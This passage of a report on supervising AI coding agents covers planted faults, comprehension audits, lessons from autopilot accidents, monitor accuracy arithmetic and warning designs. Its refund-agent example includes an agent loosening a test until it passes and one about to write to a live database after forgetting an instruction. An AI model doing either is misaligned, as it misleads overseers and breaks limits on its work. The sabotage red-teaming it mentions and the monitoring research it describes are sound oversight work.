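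Planted faults can also help estimate how many real faults a supervisor misses. Suppose a supervisor catches 8 of 20 planted faults, or 40%, and 4 real ones in the same period. If the real faults are equally hard to find, there were about 4/0.4 = 10 of them, and the supervisor missed six. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption. It rises to about 50 if the real faults were as hard to find as those in the experiment's hardest task, where participants caught 8%, and falls to about five if they were as easy as those in the easiest task.

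Sessions with a deleted instruction, like those suggested for training a probe, could serve as planted faults to test whether supervisors notice an agent's loss of understanding. The harness would have to keep the resulting patches out of the product, even if the supervisor approved them. In a related proposal, Chan and colleagues suggest directing an AI system to sabotage research work to see if a company's safeguards catch it. Bodkin and colleagues call this oversight red-teaming. The proposal focuses more on automated safeguards than on people.

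Moray and Inagaki's objection applies here too. If real failures are rare and easy to repair, planted faults will make supervisors check the work more than they need to. Planted faults make more sense for changes to the customer database than for changes to a helper function.

### Comprehension audits

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing whether people understand the work they are responsible for. They designed comprehension audits for companies that use AI to develop new AI systems, but the procedure could apply to other software:

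1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a completed experiment or a change to a system. It may include hundreds of separate edits by agents.
2. The people responsible explain it to the auditors without help from AI, as in the oral defense of a thesis. They must understand the design, the behavior of the code and the process in depth, and be familiar with the main results. They don't have to explain the inner workings of AI models beyond what the field understands.
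3. The auditors grade the group as a whole, so one person doesn't have to know everything.
4. If the group fails, it stops work on the contribution and on any release that depends on it until it has fixed the problem. After repeated failures, the unit loses its permission to release products and has to withdraw the affected releases.

In the refund example, an auditor might ask which unit the ledger uses and what the agent was not allowed to change. A supervisor who had relied on the agent's summary would probably get the first question wrong. Someone who answered both correctly could still have missed the agent's mistake, but would know enough to recognize it.

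Auditing a sample can reveal a habit more easily than a single lapse. Suppose an engineer is responsible for 40 contributions a year and doesn't understand half of them. If auditors examine each contribution with a probability of 5%, the chance that they find at least one failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05 \times 0.5)^{40} = 0.64.$$

The chance that they examine any particular contribution is still only 5%, so an audit is a poor way to catch one forgotten instruction.

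Bodkin and colleagues haven't tested the audits, but they do have data on whether audits are needed. In leading open-source AI projects, human review comments per line of code fell as the amount of code grew, and the rate was far lower still for accounts that run fleets of automated agents. Reviewers may read code without commenting, so fewer comments don't necessarily mean less understanding, but the trend is consistent with reviewers falling behind.

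The prospect of an audit might help more than the audit itself. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. Accountability may therefore reduce the bias even though instructions to be careful don't. But a one-in-twenty chance of an audit may not make a busy developer feel accountable for the patch on the screen.

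## Designing a warning that supervisors can use

Audits and planted faults might make supervisors more careful overall, but someone running several agents still has to choose which to check. A warning can help if it comes early enough and is right often enough that the supervisor keeps reading it.

### Automation that compensates silently

Norman (1989), in *The "Problem" of Automation*, argued that the trouble with automation is poor feedback, not too much automation. Automatic equipment often corrects for a growing problem without giving any sign of it. People find out only when the equipment can no longer compensate, which leaves them little time to work out what is wrong.

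One of Norman's examples is China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that was cruising at 41,000 feet over the Pacific in February 1985 when its outer right engine lost power. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), the autopilot kept the aircraft from rolling to the right by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. It could not control the rudder, which pilots are trained to use in this situation.

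| Time | Control wheel | Bank of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the autopilot's limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | at the limit | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

*Approximate values from the flight recorder.*

The engine failed completely at about 10:12:42. For more than a minute after that, the aircraft flew almost level. Only the falling airspeed and the control wheel showed that the situation was getting worse. The captain was watching the airspeed and had no hands on the wheel. When the captain disconnected the autopilot at about 10:14:50, the aircraft rolled over and dived. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet. Two of the 274 people on board were seriously injured.

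The NTSB blamed the accident mainly on the captain, who was preoccupied with the engine and failed to monitor the instruments. It listed over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor, because the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control. Norman blames the design instead. The silent autopilot hid the best clue to the danger, but it didn't make the accident inevitable, since the same engine had lost thrust on two earlier flights without an upset.

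Norman suggests that if the first officer had been flying by hand, they would probably have said something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more", and the captain would have looked into it. A simple automatic warning might have the same effect. In a later accident near Detroit, ice built up on the wings of a Comair aircraft flying on autopilot. The NTSB's *Comair Findings* conclude that the pilots might have avoided the upset if a warning had come when the aircraft first exceeded the autopilot's maximum bank limits.

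Coding agents compensate silently too. The refund agent might retry a failed edit six times, reread the ledger module after every attempt, and finally loosen a test until it passes, while the supervisor sees only the finished patch. The harness could show how hard the agent is working, for example by comparing failed edits and repeated reads in the last half hour with those earlier in the run.

The supervisor also has to notice the information. Norman describes a flight on which the autopilot was quietly correcting for a fuel leak. The control wheel had turned visibly to one side, but neither pilot noticed until the flight engineer mentioned an odd fuel reading. When Norman took part in an informal re-creation of the incident in a NASA simulator, the flight engineer missed the wheel's position despite having read the accident report. Similarly, a coding agent's session log contains the evidence,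 but a busy supervisor is unlikely to see it.

A display of effort can reveal that an agent is struggling, but not that it has forgotten an instruction and is working smoothly without it. Norman acknowledged that a program can easily watch for one known problem, but that nobody knew how to build one that would comment sensibly on any problem. Language models can now comment on almost anything, but an agent's understanding of its task limits how good its comments can be.

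### How often a warning is right

Suppose a supervisor's agents make 1,000 runs, of which 200 fail. A monitor gives each run a risk score, and the harness sets the threshold so that 10% of successful runs trigger a false alarm. The number of correct warnings then depends on how well the scores separate failed runs from successful ones.

A common simplification is that the scores of failed and successful runs both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with the same spread. If the averages of the two groups are $d'$ standard deviations apart, then

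$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt{2}}\right), \qquad \text{hit rate} = \Phi(d' - 1.28),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The 1.28 comes from the threshold, since 10% of successful runs score more than 1.28 standard deviations above their average.

An AUROC of 0.55, roughly what early monitors achieve within a task, gives a $d'$ of 0.18 and a hit rate of 13.5%. An AUROC of 0.85 gives a $d'$ of 1.47 and a hit rate of 57.3%.

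| | AUROC 0.55 | AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that trigger a warning | 27 of 200 | 115 of 200 |
| False alarms | 80 of 800 | 80 of 800 |
| Warnings that are right | 25% | 59% |
| Runs without a warning that fail anyway | 173 of 893 (19%) | 85 of 805 (11%) |

The weaker monitor is almost useless. Of the runs it flags, 25% fail, compared with 20% of all runs and 19% of the runs it doesn't flag.

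Even the better monitor gives mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs involve a forgotten instruction, and the monitor detects these with an AUROC of 0.85, it will catch about 11 of them and raise 98 false alarms. Only about one warning in ten will be right, but a quick check of each may still be worthwhile if a mistake would be serious.

People find this kind of calculation hard to do in their heads. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport scanner that recognizes 95% of threats and passes 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, only 16% of the scanner's alarms are right, although many people would guess 95%.

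Du and colleagues tested which reliability figures help people use an imperfect threat detector. Sixty participants used a joystick to keep a simulated swarm of drones level while checking the drones' photos for threats. They could view only one task at a time, and the detector alerted them when it found a threat. One group learned how often the detector was right when it raised an alarm and how often it was right when it stayed silent. A second group learned its overall accuracy. A third learned what share of threats it caught and what share of harmless cases it correctly left unflagged. The first two groups relied on the detector more appropriately and scored higher than the third.

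A harness should therefore show the supervisor how often warnings of the same kind have been right, rather than advertise a monitor as "catching 57% of failures". It can calculate this from the supervisor's own verdicts on past warnings, although the figure will be uncertain until there are a few dozen. The supervisor also needs to know how often unflagged runs fail, which requires someone to check a sample of them.

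### What false alarms and misses do to people

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to an alarm system: compliance, the tendency to act when the alarm sounds, and reliance, the tendency to do nothing while it is silent. A supervisor who opens the patch after every warning is complying with the monitor, and one who merges every unflagged patch unread is relying on it.

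*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) found that false alarms reduce both compliance and reliance, although one would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance. In the experiment, 32 students tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which went out of its safe range in half of the trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, one had an alarm that gave many false alarms, and one had an alarm that missed many events. Participants knew which kind of error to expect.

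| Alarm | Failures signaled | False alarms | Sensitivity ($d'$) | Response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Many misses | 8 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 of 40 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |

*The last two columns describe the participants. A higher $d'$ means that they were better at telling failures from normal readings.*

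People whose alarm often went off falsely were slower and less accurate than people with no alarm, even though it signaled every failure. They usually agreed with its correct alarms, but the delay suggests that they checked the gauge first. They also accepted about a third of the false alarms. Their tracking suffered even while the alarm was silent, when nothing had failed and they had no reason to look at the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people come to distrust the whole system.

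Misses did less damage. People whose alarm missed some failures responded to it just as quickly as people with a perfect alarm, and they caught about 95% of the failures it missed. But they could see the gauge, and a coding agent's supervisor has no gauge for forgotten instructions, so a miss may well do more harm than this experiment suggests. The false alarm rate was also extreme, at 80% of normal trials.

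The cry-wolf effect, the tendency to ignore an alarm after too many false ones, doesn't always appear. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined 497 alerts at five US air traffic control facilities. These alerts warn that two aircraft may soon get too close. Overall, 47% were false, but controllers at the facilities with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them.

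Controllers often acted before the alert came because they were already watching the aircraft, so the alert confirmed what they could see for themselves. Most supervisors of coding agents don't follow the work that closely, so they depend more on the warning and have less information to judge it by.

False alarm rates can also be far higher than 47%. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports an extreme case, in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. At that rate, ignoring an alert is nearly always correct, and a real alert looks the same as a false one.

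### Four ways to present a warning

The same suspicion about the refund agent could reach its supervisor in several forms:

| Format | Example | What the supervisor learns |
|---|---|---|
| Binary alarm | "This run may fail" | The risk score has passed a threshold |
| Likelihood alarm | "Caution" or "Warning", depending on the score | Roughly how likely it is that something is wrong |
| Confidence display | "Chance of success: 62%, down from 81% an hour ago" | How the estimate is changing |
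| Statement of what the agent no longer knows | "The agent no longer has your instruction to leave the live customer database alone" | What is missing, and what to check |

A binary alarm is the easiest to build, but it doesn't show how strong the evidence is. Norman criticized cockpits in which every instrument has its own threshold and buzzer. A harness that added separate alarms for repeated reads, failed tests, long runs and low confidence would repeat that design.

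#### Likelihood alarms

A likelihood alarm adds a second threshold to the single one in a binary alarm. In *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, Wiczorek and Manzey compared the two. Sixty people ordered chemicals for a simulated plant and decided which containers of the finished product needed repair. Both alarm systems flagged the same number of containers. The binary alarm showed red for all of these, while the likelihood alarm showed red for a few that were very probably faulty and amber for the other flagged containers.

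People trusted the likelihood alarm more and did better at both tasks. When they could check a container before deciding, they made better repair decisions with either system, but with the binary alarm the extra checking hurt their work on the orders. This didn't happen with the likelihood alarm, which helped them decide which containers were worth checking. Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk found in *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems* that people made even fewer wrong decisions with four levels than with three (counting "no alarm" as a level).

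But grading works only if the underlying score is good. Suppose the harness in the earlier example issues a "Warning" at a stricter threshold that only 1% of successful runs pass, and a "Caution" for other runs that pass the original threshold:

| | AUROC 0.55 | AUROC 0.85 |
|---|---|---|
| "Warning" | 11 runs, 28% right | 47 runs, 83% right |
| "Caution" | 96 runs, 25% right | 148 runs, 51% right |

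A supervisor using the better monitor can open the 47 runs immediately and the others later. The weaker monitor's two labels mean almost the same thing, so "Warning" would give a false impression of certainty.

#### Confidence displays

A confidence display shows the current estimate continuously, so the supervisor can see it change. This matters because an automated system that is reliable on average can still be unreliable at a particular moment. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) argues that people who use AI advice need to adjust their trust whenever the system's performance fluctuates or its advice conflicts with other information.

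McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested such a display with 30 instructor pilots, who each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. A neural network helped them detect and deal with ice on the aircraft. All the pilots knew how reliable the system was overall, and half also saw its confidence, updated as they flew.

The pilots who saw the system's changing confidence had significantly fewer ice-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work, and they estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. The reversals are especially relevant to coding, because a supervisor who has approved an agent's plan may also be slow to abandon it.

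Such displays do not always help. Du and colleagues cite a sonar experiment in which showing people the likelihood that a target was present did not make them better at distinguishing targets from noise. How the display presents the likelihood may matter. In another study they describe, people distinguishing friendly soldiers from others relied on an automated aid more appropriately when its display combined the identification with its likelihood than when it showed the two separately. A harness could therefore put the likelihood inside the warning instead of on a separate dashboard.

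For coding agents, the main difficulty is that a supervisor can't take a falling confidence score as a sign of trouble. In Kaddour and colleagues' tests, confidence fell about as much during successful runs as during failed ones. The score may also not change at all when an agent forgets an instruction.

#### Explanations and workload

The opposite approach is to show the supervisor more of what the agent is doing and why. Mitchell and colleagues object that an agent generates reasoning, plans and tool requests faster than anyone can review them. They recommend interfaces that help supervisors regain situation awareness. Norman saw a similar problem in cockpits, where attempts at better feedback either left out too much or turned into a nagging "back-seat driver".

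More explanation doesn't reliably lead to better judgment either. Dhanorkar and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on wrong AI answers when the AI expressed uncertainty in words, but also a warning that biases and superficial features can lead people to misread explanations. An agent could explain clearly, accurately and persuasively why it is changing the customer database and still not mention the forgotten rule.

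#### What the agent no longer knows

A statement of what is missing avoids some of these problems. The supervisor doesn't have to interpret a score or read through the agent's reasoning, and can often tell from memory whether the missing instruction still applies.

This format is also suited to the problem in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, where most people checked the agent's code but often with tests too general to reveal the defect. Supervisors know where to look if a warning mentions the database, whereas a warning that the run "may fail" invites the same kind of general check.

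A warning that lists missing instructions has limited coverage, because the harness can report a missing instruction only if it has kept its own copy. It can't list everything else the agent has forgotten, such as a conclusion about the ledger that the agent reached in its reasoning but never wrote down. A risk score might pick up signs of such a loss, so the two formats complement each other.

None of these display experiments involved coding agents. Researchers could compare the formats by giving developers saved sessions, in half of which the agent has lost an instruction. Each developer would see one kind of warning, and every kind would have the same hit and false-alarm rates. The researchers would measure how many violations the developers stopped, how much good work they rejected and how long they took. The study would also need a control group without warnings, since Dixon and colleagues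 found that a bad alarm can be worse than none.

### A sample warning

The following illustration is invented, including its figures. At 9:14, the supervisor told the refund agent to leave the live customer database alone. A summary at 11:02 left the instruction out. At 12:20, the agent is about to correct some old refunds with a script that writes to a customer database. The harness pauses it and shows this:

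| Part | Text on the supervisor's screen |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Paused before running fix_old_refunds.py, which appears to write to the live customer database. No records have changed. |
| Evidence | At 9:14 you wrote: "Leave the live customer database alone." The 11:02 summary omits this. When asked in a copy of the session, the agent did not list it as a restriction. |
| Affected files | The agent has changed two files since 11:02: fix_old_refunds.py (new) and database_settings.py (edited). |
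| Suggested check | Open database_settings.py at line 12 and see which database the script will use. |
| Track record | 14 of the last 20 warnings of this kind were right. |
| Options | Restore the instruction and ask for another method; allow this script once; withdraw the instruction. |

The warning triggers only when the instruction is missing from the agent's context and the agent is about to do something the instruction covers. Either condition alone would cause too many interruptions. Compaction often drops instructions about what to leave alone, but many of those would never have mattered. An agent that still has the instruction may have a good reason to open the database settings, such as to read them.

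The harness checks for the trigger before the script runs, so the coding agent can wait while the supervisor catches up on the work, even if that takes 15 minutes. The captain of Flight 006, by contrast, had to understand the problem while the aircraft was already rolling over.

The evidence puts the supervisor's words beside the action that conflicts with them, which should make the conflict harder to overlook. The supervisor can also see from the time of the summary that the agent may have been working without the instruction for 78 minutes, so the list of affected files starts from the summary.

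The suggested check relies on the settings file rather than the agent, because the agent would judge the script without the missing rule. Line 12 might also show that the script uses a test copy of the database, which would make the warning false. The supervisor could then allow the script within a minute, and the harness would count the warning as wrong in its track record.

The supervisor could also have changed the rule. Perhaps at 10:30 they wrote that the agent could correct old refunds directly, and the harness failed to connect that message with the earlier one. The warning therefore reports that the instruction is missing, not that the agent broke a rule. The last option lets the supervisor withdraw the instruction so that the same warning doesn't return.

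A better harness would have restored the instruction at 11:02, right after the summary left it out. It should still report the repair, perhaps as a line in a status panel that doesn't interrupt anyone. If it silently repaired every summary, it would be compensating like the autopilot, and the supervisor wouldn't learn that this agent's summaries keep losing instructions. Three such lines in one morning would be a good reason to read the latest summary in full.

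The pause before the script would still be useful as a second check, because a model that compares summaries with instructions will sometimes miss an omission. Both checks work best for a rule about something the harness can recognize, such as a database, a folder or a command. If the supervisor had written only "be careful with customer data", the harness would have had no clear action to detect. It could prompt the supervisor at the start of the job to specify which files and databases the rule covers.
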